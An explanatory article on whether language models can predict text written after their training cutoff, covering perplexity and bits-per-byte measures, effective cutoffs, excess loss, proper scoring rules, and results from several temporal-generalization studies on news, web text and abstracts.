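# Can language models predict text from after their training period?

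## Language models, dates and text from later periods

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web, that ends at some date. People then use the model on text written after that date. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the name temporal generalization to a model's ability to predict text from after its training period. They worried about this ability because translation and dialogue systems learn from sentences that users have already produced and then work on sentences that users will produce later.

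Language models predict text from after their training period somewhat less well than text from within it. It is less clear what a model can produce when asked for a document from a later period. It may have learned how writing changes over time and be able to extend those changes, or it may only be able to reproduce the most recent period in its training data.

### How a model predicts text, and how researchers score it

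The models behind chatbots predict text from left to right. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a program can also use these probabilities to write, by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Researchers can therefore study a model by scoring how well it predicts a real document from a later year, or by asking it to write a document from a later year and reading the result.

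Masked language models learn to predict tokens from the words on both sides. During training of BERT, the best-known of these models, a procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a blank. The network predicts the original tokens, and only the picked tokens count towards its score. Jurafsky and Martin note that people generally do not use such models to generate text. A masked model can show which word best fits a sentence from a given year, but this is weak evidence about whole documents.

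The score in both cases is the loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred, so it is close to zero when that probability was high and grows as the probability falls. The loss for a text is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 4 means that the average loss is the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

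An example with invented probabilities shows how the date of a model's training text affects its predictions. The headline "Ardern met ministers" is 20 bytes long (in plain English text, one character is one byte). Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, so her name would be rare in news text that stops a year earlier. Suppose two models use the same tokenizer, which splits the headline into four tokens, but one model was trained on newer text. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, one with probability 1/4 takes two bits, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and so on.

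| Token | Newer model | Cost in bits | Older model | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ard | 1/16 | 4 | 1/256 | 8 |
| ern | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| met | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| ministers | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole headline | | 8 | | 12 |

The newer model has a loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. The older model has a loss of 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8. Most papers use natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.693, so they would give these losses as 1.39 and 2.08. The older model's perplexity is twice as high because of one unfamiliar name, although the two models did equally well on everything else.

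Perplexity depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes. If another tokenizer cut the headline into five tokens, and its model also spent 8 bits in total, the perplexity would drop to about 3 with no improvement in prediction. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often divide by the length of the text in bytes. The formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss / 0.693)

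This gives (4/20) × 2 = 0.4 bits per byte for the newer model and 0.6 for the older one. The five-token version also gives 0.4.

This measure depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The scores for two released tokenizers, both with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same test. That is larger than the gap between the two models in the example above, so a comparison of old and new models is safest when both use the same tokenizer.

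### Training cutoffs and missing dates

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Developers often publish a single cutoff for a model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge always extends to that date. They used about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on all the versions and called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

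The Pile, an open training collection, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020 and gives it extra weight. As expected, models trained on it had their lowest perplexity on text from that month. RedPajama's training data include a copy from 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in those data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of articles from other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses many of them. This complicates the idea of a model's "recent past", since a model with a 2023 cutoff may be best at predicting the 2019 version of a subject.

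The network usually receives a document's tokens without the date it was written, and the people who assemble the data often do not know the date. Web snapshots published by the non-profit Common Crawl supply much of the training text, and Cheng and colleagues found that a snapshot from 2023 holds many pages that are years older. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, had to leave one large web corpus out of their analysis because it has no date field. Old books pose the same problem. The pipeline in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) combines facts about authors, catalogue entries and language models' guesses to estimate when the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, were first published.

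Undated text still carries information about time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. For 1960, "was" is far more likely than "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied present. Across 13 models that had received only the initial training on raw text, this year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method. The verb method gives RedPajama an implied present of 2021, two years later than its Wikipedia knowledge indicates, so a model does not necessarily have one consistent present.

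### Why a random split hides the effect of time

Developers usually test a model by shuffling their documents, holding some back and measuring the loss on those. Thomas and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all documents, including future ones, are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. If so, the loss on the held-back documents is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text.

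Shuffling documents before splitting them puts text from every month in both the training and test sets. A name that enters the news in the last year of the collection appears in both, so the model is never tested on names that became common after its training ended. Lazaridou and colleagues argued that text is a time series, so researchers should train on the earlier part and test on what follows. They also pointed to GPT-3, a 2020 model whose developers trained it on web text from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on tasks from 2014 to 2017.

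The assumption that the distribution of text stays the same is false for web text. Thomas and colleagues examined three corpora that begin in 2013 and found that the mix of topics and of parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix in nearly every later year. Changes in how people write explain only part of this shift. Common Crawl also widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. To predict the documents in a later corpus perfectly, a model would have to predict decisions about what to crawl as well as events in the world.

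### The proposal to ask for later documents

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, base their argument on that mixture of world and collection process. They compare the gathering of training data to a camera pointed at the world, and a language model to a predictor of what the camera will show. A user can condition the predictor by supplying some circumstances, and the model then fills in what most likely goes with them. These circumstances can include a later date. The paper, which is about AI safety, gives the example of the content of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. A good prediction of that page would require a plausible course of events between now and then, and it might contain research that nobody has done yet.

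Hubinger and colleagues doubted that the models of the time would predict text from after their training period. A model trained on footage from a continuously filming camera predicts the future whenever it predicts the next frame. In ordinary language model training, the order of tokens gives little information about the order of events, and the model has to estimate the date of collection as a hidden variable. A model given a page dated 2050 could treat it as coming from 2050 or as written in the present. A model that has never had future text in its training data may favour the second explanation, and they call the result a "counterfactual present". However, training text already spans many dates, and developers often train a finished model further on newer text, so documents from after the original cutoff are not such a strange addition.

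Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models mostly produced counterfactual presents, though they acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when explicitly instructed to write from a future date. A related model often judged a newspaper excerpt inauthentic when it was dated after 2022 but authentic when the same excerpt had an earlier date. Its judgements were erratic, though. It could reject an excerpt dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues also drafted an example in which a future date seemed to produce a better answer, but they removed it when further trials left them unsure that the effect was real. Judging whether a dated text is genuine is also a different task from writing one, so the newspaper trials are weak evidence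 of what the model could have written.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that training could probably fix the problem, and suggested two ways to do it. Developers could train the model on text in chronological order, so that it always learns from past text and must predict what comes next. But nearly all the practice would then be over very short intervals, and skill at predicting the next minute may not carry over to the next decade. Alternatively, developers could attach the date and web address to every training document, so that a user can later enter a future date in the same field. That works only if the model treats the field as reliable, and Hubinger and colleagues recommended that developers never put false dates into the training data. They were undecided on whether success would be desirable, because documents from the future might include the output of dangerous AI systems. They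 also listed as an open problem whether models try to predict the future or just write fiction about it.

### Two readings of a dated document

Suppose a model with a 2026 cutoff is given the masthead of a newspaper dated March 2031 and writes the front page. On the extrapolation reading, the model has learned from decades of text that some words spread and others fade, office-holders leave, prices rise, and a subject that fills the news one year gets little coverage a few years later. Given the later date, the model would apply those patterns over five more years and write a page that a newspaper could plausibly print in 2031, even if the particular events on it never happen.

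On the recent-past reading, the date has little effect on the rest of the text. A newspaper page dated 2031 has the people, worries and phrasing of 2026, or of whichever earlier year fills most of the training data. This reading also covers science fiction, because a page full of flying cars reproduces how writers before the training cutoff imagined the future, even though it doesn't resemble a 2026 newspaper.

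A single model may fit one reading for some features of its text and the other reading for the rest. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models in a prompt that it was some other year, then asked for the current year. The answer matched the prompt in 94.6% of trials over 351 target years, but the verb test gave the new year in only 1.7%, so the models usually named the new year without changing their tenses to match. Further training on text with shifted years moved the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models. This favours the recent-past reading, but only for verb tense in ordinary models. These models could still have learned how vocabulary and subjects change from year to year, and training with a date on every document, as Hubinger and colleagues proposed, might change the tenses too.

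## What would count as predicting later text

A model that extrapolates from past changes and a model that only repeats the recent past would both do worse on text from after their training cutoff, so a higher loss on that text does not show which kind a model is. Telling them apart requires knowing what the loss consists of and how much of it any predictor could have avoided.

### What the loss on later text contains

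Let P be the true distribution of text from some period and Q the distribution that a model assigns. The model's average loss on text from that period, or cross-entropy, has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P), the entropy of the text, is the loss of a predictor that knows P exactly. It is above zero because circumstances never fully determine what people write. Two reporters at the same press conference will write different sentences. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains the divergence as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode text from P with a code designed for Q.

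Researchers can estimate the cross-entropy from a model's average loss on a sample of real documents, but they cannot estimate the entropy and divergence that make it up. Estimating the divergence also requires an estimate of a perfect predictor's loss, as Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Predictions to Decisions*. Counting words in the test text does not provide that estimate. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves the formula for a fixed test text and for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. In that proof, the entropy depends on how often each word follows each context in the test text, and it is significant only for very short contexts. A long passage usually occurs once, so only one word follows it and the count gives an entropy of zero.

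Excess loss avoids this problem by subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test period from the loss of the older model. Both models predict the same text, so its entropy cancels, leaving the older model's divergence minus the newer model's. Lazaridou and colleagues made such a comparison because some months have longer documents, which raises perplexity for any model. If the two models are also the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, their general weaknesses should roughly cancel too.

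### An office that may change hands

Excess loss still includes loss from news that nobody could have predicted. Suppose that an office changes hands with probability 0.25 a year, that there are ten equally likely successors, and that the incumbent at the training cutoff never returns after leaving. Two years after the cutoff, that incumbent is still in office with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and each of the ten successors is in office with probability 0.4375 / 10 = 0.04375.

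A sentence from that later date names the office-holder. A calibrated forecaster assigns these probabilities to the possible names. An overconfident forecaster assigns 0.99 to the incumbent and 0.001 to each successor. A model trained on text from the test period assigns 1 to the correct name because its training data contained the answer.

| Predictor | Loss in bits if the incumbent stays | Loss in bits if a successor takes over | Expected loss in bits |
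|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 0.83 | 4.51 | 2.44 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 0.01 | 9.97 | 4.37 |
| Model trained on the test period | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calibrated forecaster has an expected excess loss of 2.44 bits on this name, even though it could not have done better. An excess loss above zero therefore does not prove that a model failed to extrapolate. Only the overconfident forecaster's additional 1.93 bits were avoidable.

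Accuracy does not capture this difference, because both forecasters name the incumbent as their best guess and are right 56.25% of the time. The incumbent remains the most likely single name for eight years, so throughout that time an ideal forecaster would give the same answer to a quiz question as a model that repeats its training data.

A better measure would be strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define to mean that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Logarithmic loss has this property because the expected extra loss from stating other probabilities equals the divergence between the true and stated distributions, which is zero only when they match. The advantage of stating the true probabilities appears only over many cases. On any one office, the overconfident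 forecaster scores better whenever the incumbent stays, which is more than half the time. One election can also replace a whole cabinet, so twenty ministers in the same country may provide little more evidence than one.

### News, missed change and changes in the corpus

The same split applies to whole documents. Before the test period begins, events could turn out in many ways, and each would lead to a different distribution P. Let M be the average of these distributions, weighted by how likely each course of events is given everything before the cutoff. M is then the best possible forecast, and for any model Q:

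average of D(P‖Q) = average of D(P‖M) + D(M‖Q)

The averages are over the possible courses of events. The first term on the right is the loss from unforeseeable news, and the second is the loss from foreseeable change that the model missed. For the overconfident forecaster above, these are 2.44 and 1.93 bits.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, analysed a general version of the first term by comparing the best predictor that learns from data with an "omniscient" one that knows the process behind the data. Under logarithmic loss, the gap between them equals the information that the unknown process carries about the outcome, beyond what the data provide. In their setting, the past data come from the same process as the outcome, so the gap narrows as the data grow. An election held after the cutoff is different because more old text can improve the estimated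 odds but cannot determine the result.

A model that only copies its training period has a higher minimum loss on later data. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) proves this for models that generate graphs (networks of nodes and links) that change over time. Even a model that fits the earlier period perfectly diverges from the later one, and beyond some point, fitting the earlier period more closely increases the divergence. A model that extrapolates could do better, since part of the divergence may be foreseeable change, but no model can expect to do better than M.

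Possible events also include decisions about what to crawl, such as Common Crawl's decision to expand in 2017. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 114 Common Crawl snapshots and found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages dropped sharply in 2017. Thomas and colleagues found more gradual changes, with web documents becoming longer and easier to compress over the years. In the two corpora that extend past 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A model could lower its loss by continuing such trends without predicting anything about politics or science.

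Using text from a single source reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) considered it "hardly possible" to separate change over time from change in subject matter, because even one source may cover different subjects in different years. A single figure for excess loss therefore combines the effects of news, missed change and changes in the corpus, and a study needs further comparisons to separate them.

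### Four achievements

A model can succeed at predicting later text in at least four ways, and it may manage some of them without the others.

A model can get stable facts right by repeating its training data, so success on them is no evidence of extrapolation. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the capital of Alaska, which will probably be the same in twenty years, with the state's governor, who is nearly impossible to predict. It therefore makes sense to score the Wikipedia facts that changed between snapshots separately from those that stayed the same, as Li and colleagues did.

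For facts like the governor's name, a model can become less certain the further ahead it predicts. In the office example, the calibrated forecaster's expected loss rises from 1.64 bits after one year to 3.32 after five. Dhingra and colleagues proposed testing for this by asking a model where something will be in a future year. The Space Needle tower will still be in Seattle, but the NBA All-Star basketball game often moves to a new city. The entropy of the model's answers should be higher for the game and rise faster as the year gets later. They caution that entropy also depends on how many answers are possible. A model confused by an unfamiliar year would also become less certain, so a model's uncertainty has to match how often such facts change.

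A system can express this uncertainty well without knowing what has happened since its cutoff. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a method that estimates how long each fact will stay true and lowers a question-answering model's confidence accordingly. Adjusting confidence this way improved calibration more than giving the model newer documents, although the documents improved its accuracy. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every question also helped, but less than adjusting it for each fact.

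Continuing a trend differs from persistence because it forecasts a change from the latest period. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) gives the example of "pretrain", which became much more common in abstracts of language-processing papers after 2018. If a word's frequency was 2, 3 and then 4 per thousand words in successive years, persistence predicts 4 for the next year and a straight line predicts 5. Li and Flanigan accept that no such method can predict random events, new names or chance discoveries. Trends also end, so a model that always continues them will sometimes do worse than persistence.

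The hardest kind of prediction is writing whole documents that are consistent with a changed world. Wen and colleagues use two forecasters of a coin to show why separate predictions are not enough. One believes that each toss lands tails with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The other believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. Both give any toss, taken alone, a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

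Public offices can be linked in the same way. Suppose a change of government always replaces both the prime minister and the finance minister, and the probability of a change within two years is 0.4375. A program that has the right probabilities for each office but draws the two names separately would combine an old minister with a new one on 49% of its pages, and none of those pages could be true. Questions with one blank cannot detect this error because they test one name at a time. The loss on whole documents does penalize it, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, but a few contradictory names have little effect on an average over hundreds of ordinary words.

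One of Li and Flanigan's models repeatedly introduced fashionable research terms incoherently. In one abstract, it described a focus on information extraction and then special attention to summarizing multiple documents. A model can thus learn which terms are becoming more common without being able to write a sensible document about them.

### Scoring a real document and writing a new one

Predicting a real document from 2031 is a different test from writing one, even for the same model. When researchers score a real article, the model predicts each word from the actual words before it. If the article opens with a new prime minister's name, the model may give that name a very low probability, but it can copy the name afterwards, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that this makes second mentions much easier to predict. The opening may also report a war or an election, which makes the rest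 of the article easier to predict. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by making good use of the news in the article.

If a prompt contains only a masthead and a date in 2031, the model has to produce everything specific to 2031 from patterns it learned before its cutoff. Real later articles contain news from the new period, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model can write a plausible one from a date.

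A model can also write plausible later pages without predicting the real ones well. The calibrated forecaster has a loss of 4.51 bits when a real article names a successor, but it could write a plausible page naming any of the ten. The proposal to ask models for later documents requires only plausible pages.

The names in generated pages also depend on how a program draws tokens. If it samples from the calibrated forecaster's probabilities, about 56% of the pages set two years ahead will name the incumbent. Many programs lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1, which raises the incumbent's share to 94%. Always taking the most likely name raises it to 100%. Someone who reads only pages generated in either of these last two ways could mistake a well-calibrated forecaster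 for a model that doesn't account for the passage of time.

Writing also introduces errors unrelated to dates. During training, a model continues real text, but when it writes, it continues its own output, so small mistakes can accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this in four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was given 128 tokens of a real text and wrote up to 1,024 more. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly through a document, but their uncertainty about their own text kept rising. On Wikipedia articles and stories, large models were almost as badly affected as small ones.

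The usual remedy is to block unlikely tokens, which improves the text but makes it less varied. Cao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions also lowers their uncertainty, and that the largest models become too certain. When writing dated documents, such models could produce too few pages on which anything has changed. A study of pages dated 2031 should therefore also ask the model for pages from a year within its training period. Faults that appear in both sets are general weaknesses in the model's writing.

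### Comparisons that a convincing study needs

A study that scores a model on real later text needs a reference model of the same design trained on text from the test period. Research groups have built this reference model in different ways. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year's text. Lazaridou and colleagues collected text backwards from the end of the test period until they had as much as the older model was trained on. The test period therefore supplied only 6.3% of the reference model's text in one news collection, compared with 34.8% in another. Li and colleagues used a single model trained on all months up to July 2024. The groups' figures are not directly comparable, because the same older model looks worse next to a reference model trained on more of the test period's news.

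The study also needs a persistence baseline to show how well a predictor can do by assuming that nothing changes. One version is a model trained only on the latest period before the cutoff. With a time-aware model, researchers can run a more exact test by scoring the same later text once with its true date and once with the last date in the training data, so that any improvement comes from the date. The baseline should not be artificially weak. A forecaster that gives every incumbent a probability of 0.99 is easy to beat, but one that has learned how often offices change hands can match the ideal forecast in the example above while still naming the incumbent as its best guess.

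The remaining baseline is trend extrapolation, which for text could mean fitting a line or a simple statistical model to past word frequencies. Thomas and colleagues compared persistence with such methods, though they were predicting models' future benchmark scores. Persistence, which uses the latest score, had about a third less error than the average of all past scores for yearly predictions and a fifth less for monthly ones. For monthly predictions, every time-series method they tried did better than persistence.

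If a language model beats persistence, which assumes word frequencies stay at their latest values, but only matches a linear trend fitted to past frequencies, it has learned to continue trends and perhaps nothing more. For evidence that it has learned more, it would have to beat both baselines on text written after its cutoff that hasn't leaked into its training data. It could do this by anticipating how changes interact, for example that a rising research method will replace an older one, and by writing documents that are consistent with that change throughout.

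## Training on earlier text and testing on later text

The most direct way to measure temporal generalization is to train a model on text up to some date and score it on later text. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2021 for news and scientific abstracts, and most later studies follow their design. The design measures well how much worse a model predicts later text, but it is harder to tell from the results how much of the extra loss a better forecaster could have avoided.

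### News and abstracts from 2018 and 2019

Lazaridou and colleagues used three collections of English text that all end in 2019. WMT is a public set of news articles that starts in 2007. CustomNews, which they assembled, goes back to 1969 and holds about 17 times as much text as WMT. The smallest, at 0.72 gigabytes, consists of abstracts from arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers.

For each collection, they trained two Transformer-XL models with 287 million parameters each. A Transformer-XL predicts text from left to right and stores its internal results for earlier passages. The earlier model was trained on text up to September 2017. The second model, the control, was trained on the same amount of text, collected backwards from the end of 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents, a thousand from each month of 2018 and 2019, none of which were in either training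 set.

| Test text | Perplexity of earlier model | Perplexity of control | Difference | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| arXiv abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

Each model had its own tokenizer, built from a sample of its training text. To make the scores comparable, Lazaridou and colleagues added up the losses on the pieces of each word and calculated perplexity per word. The earlier model's excess loss was about 0.09 bits per word on WMT, 0.11 on arXiv and 0.21 on CustomNews.

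In German news, the earlier model's perplexity was 30.87, 15% higher than the control's 26.79. The gap between the two models widened over the 24 test months in all three collections. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern with four earlier pairs of test years. They also trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, with end dates at half-year intervals from September 2012 to September 2017. The earlier a model's training text ended, the higher its perplexity on the 2018–2019 articles.

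Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fall further behind the control over time, so the widening gap does not show that the earlier model only copied its training period.

### How the control affects the size of the gap

The control's advantage comes from the other 2018–2019 documents in its training set. A model can predict an article about an election more easily if its training data include other newspapers' reports of the same election. A control with no text from the test period would have no such advantage, however much the news had changed.

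The two WMT models shared roughly nine-tenths of their training text, whereas more than a third of the CustomNews control's text came from the test period. The amount of test-period text differs even more, at about 1.4 gigabytes for the WMT control and 138 for the CustomNews control. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gaps on CustomNews and arXiv to the higher share of test-period text in those controls, which is high because both collections grew very quickly in their last years.

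The ranking in the table fits their explanation but cannot confirm it, because the three collections also differ in size and subject. The figures of 6% and 16% do not measure how quickly news goes out of date.

### Which words the earlier model predicted badly

Lazaridou and colleagues broke the WMT results down by word class. Common nouns, the most frequent class, drove the growth of the overall gap, but predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest. The difficult names included "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", which belong to people whose place in the news changed during the test period. The model also did badly on terms for social movements, such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". Predictions about politics and sport deteriorated faster than those about lifestyle.

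They then selected words that had recently become common, meaning those that occurred at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the training text or at least five times less frequent there. This gave 287 words with 87,636 mentions, among them "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The earlier model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 on all words.

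This comparison overstates what the model missed. Names are harder to predict than ordinary words for any model, and Lazaridou and colleagues did not compare the figure of 110 with the control's perplexity on the same words. They also chose the words because they had become much more frequent. A good forecaster in 2017 would have given a small probability to each of many names that might enter the news, so its probabilities for the few that did would look far too low afterwards.

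New words also explain only part of the overall gap. If the test articles were of average length for WMT, the 287 words made up about 0.7% of the text. They then added about 0.03 natural-log units per word to the earlier model's loss, while the whole gap between the models was about 0.06. Even if the control had predicted every mention of them with certainty, they would account for only about half of its lead. The rest must come from words already in use whose frequency or context had changed. Some of that change could have been foreseeable, since a word that is becoming more common often continues to do so for a while.

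The effect of earlier mentions in the same article was much larger than the effect of the training date.

| Mention of a newly common word | Perplexity of earlier model | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First in the article | 695 | 357 |
| Second, with the first still in memory | 76 | 44 |
| Second, with the first no longer in memory | 2,719 | 1,430 |

When the first mention was in memory, the model could copy the word. The figure of 2,719 comes from cases where the first mention was too far back for the model's 1,600-token memory. Only very long articles can contain such cases, since the average WMT article has 551 words. It is therefore not clear that losing the first mention made the second harder to predict than a first mention would be.

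Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar result in a reading test. They trained one model on news up to the end of 2008 and another on news up to the end of 2009, then asked both models questions about 2009 articles, placing each article before its question in the input. Both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outdated model can thus answer questions about later documents as well as a newer one when the new information is in its input.

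### Larger models and dynamic evaluation

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a larger earlier model, with 448 million parameters, 60% more than the original. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its gap to the control widened at about the same rate, with no statistically significant difference. By the end of 2019, the smaller control did better than the larger earlier model on both news collections.

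The increase from 287 to 448 million parameters is small and may change the slope too little for such a test to detect. Li and colleagues covered a wider range, with models of one and three billion parameters. They trained each model on Common Crawl snapshots in chronological order from May 2013 to July 2024, saved a version after every month, and compared each version with a reference model of the same size trained on all the months together. When both sizes had trained on the same amount of text, the loss on web pages from later months was 0.154 above the reference for the smaller model and 0.161 above it for the larger one (in natural-log units). Tripling the size therefore did not reduce the gap, although today's largest models are far larger than the ones tested.

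Lazaridou and colleagues had more success with dynamic evaluation, which means continuing to train a model on the test documents as they arrive. The model predicts a document and receives its score. A program then calculates how each parameter affected the loss on that document and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

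The updated model predicts the next document, and so on through 2018 and 2019. (In the actual experiments, the program made several such steps for each document, and it also updated the model partway through long ones.)

| Test text | Earlier model | With dynamic evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 22.17 | 21.11 |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 20.72 | 18.38 |
| arXiv abstracts | 23.07 | 20.98 | 21.38 |

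On the two news collections, dynamic evaluation closed about a fifth of the gap in perplexity. On arXiv, the updated model overtook the control after about a week of new abstracts. However, the control received no such updates, and the arXiv training set is so small that further training on abstracts of any date could improve a model. The result therefore doesn't show that one week of abstracts contained everything that had changed in science.

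The gain was largest on newly common words, where perplexity fell from 110 to 66. These words became easier to predict even at their first mention in an article, because the model had already trained on other articles containing them. Dynamic evaluation thus lets a model learn about changes soon after they appear in print, without having to predict them in advance. However, the updated model predicted text from before 2018 less well than the original did, and the decline was greater for older text.

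Updating only the bias terms, which are constants that the network adds at each layer, worked nearly as well as updating everything. The model has 198,000 of them, less than a thousandth of its parameters. Perplexity fell to 22.16 on WMT, 20.96 on CustomNews and 21.24 on arXiv. Updating the 52 million parameters that represent individual tokens helped less. Since 198,000 parameters can hardly store two years of detailed news, much of the improvement from updating the bias terms may have come from broad adjustments to word frequency or style.

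### One model for each year of web text

Thomas and colleagues avoided the problem of the mixed control by training a separate model on each year of three web corpora: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). Every model had 411 million parameters, the same tokenizer and 8.2 billion tokens of training text, so the models for any one corpus differed only in the year of their data. They tested each model on text from every year, so they could calculate excess loss on both later and earlier text, for example by testing the 2015 model on 2020 text and the 2020 model on 2015 text.

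In all three corpora, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance in either direction, but faster towards the future. Thomas and colleagues also compared the two directions for each pair of years, and found that training on the earlier year and testing on the later one was harder than the reverse. They consider this natural, because time runs one way.

Two features of web data could produce the same asymmetry. First, these corpora date each page by the year a crawler collected it, and crawlers also collect old pages. Training on the 2020 snapshots therefore includes some text from 2015, while training on the 2015 snapshots includes none from 2020. Second, Common Crawl expanded in 2017 to add pages within two links of the million most-visited websites, and a model may generalize better from the wider selection to the narrower one than the other way around.

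AI-written text became more common after 2022. A model trained before then was trained on few examples of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", so their spread may explain part of its excess loss on recent pages. AI-written text can't explain the whole effect, because the same pattern appears in DCLM-Baseline, which ends in 2022, and in the earlier years of the other two corpora.

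Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the filters that select pages for these corpora had changed. Average quality scores stayed nearly constant in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, so the filters are an unlikely cause of the shift. To measure the shift, they turned documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared the averages for different years. Over the years, the average within a corpus moved by about the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013. The year of the data can therefore matter as much for a model's training as the choice between two differently filtered corpora.

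They then tested which training text is best for predicting the year after the cutoff. Some models trained on all FineWeb text up to a given year, and others on only the last five years of it. The models with only recent text usually had lower perplexity on web pages and PubMed biomedical abstracts from the following year, but there was no clear difference on arXiv. When they trained the finished models a little further on a single year of abstracts, the latest year was always best for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 cases.

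In these comparisons, including the older text made the models' predictions worse more often than better, which suggests that the older documents pulled the predictions towards the past. If the models had been extrapolating long-run trends, the older text should have helped, because the full history contains every trend in the data and the last five years contain only the end of each.

The chronological training by Li and colleagues gave a similar result. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a model might learn to predict the future if it always trained on earlier text before later text. At the same amount of training, the three-billion-parameter model trained on the months in order had a loss on later months 0.161 above the reference, compared with 0.163 for a series of models retrained from scratch every two years on shuffled text. Training in order therefore barely improved prediction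 of later text, even though the retrained models were up to two years out of date. This was a limited test, since half of the training tokens came from the first month and the documents had no dates.

### Differences between kinds of text

Li and colleagues also tested their models on particular sources. The table gives the results for a three-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text as the one above. Each number is the model's log perplexity minus that of the reference model, so 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher. The last column averages over all pairs of a training cutoff and a later test month. The cutoff and test month are about four years apart on average.

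| Test text | Month of the training cutoff | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| News sites | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.175 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.142 |
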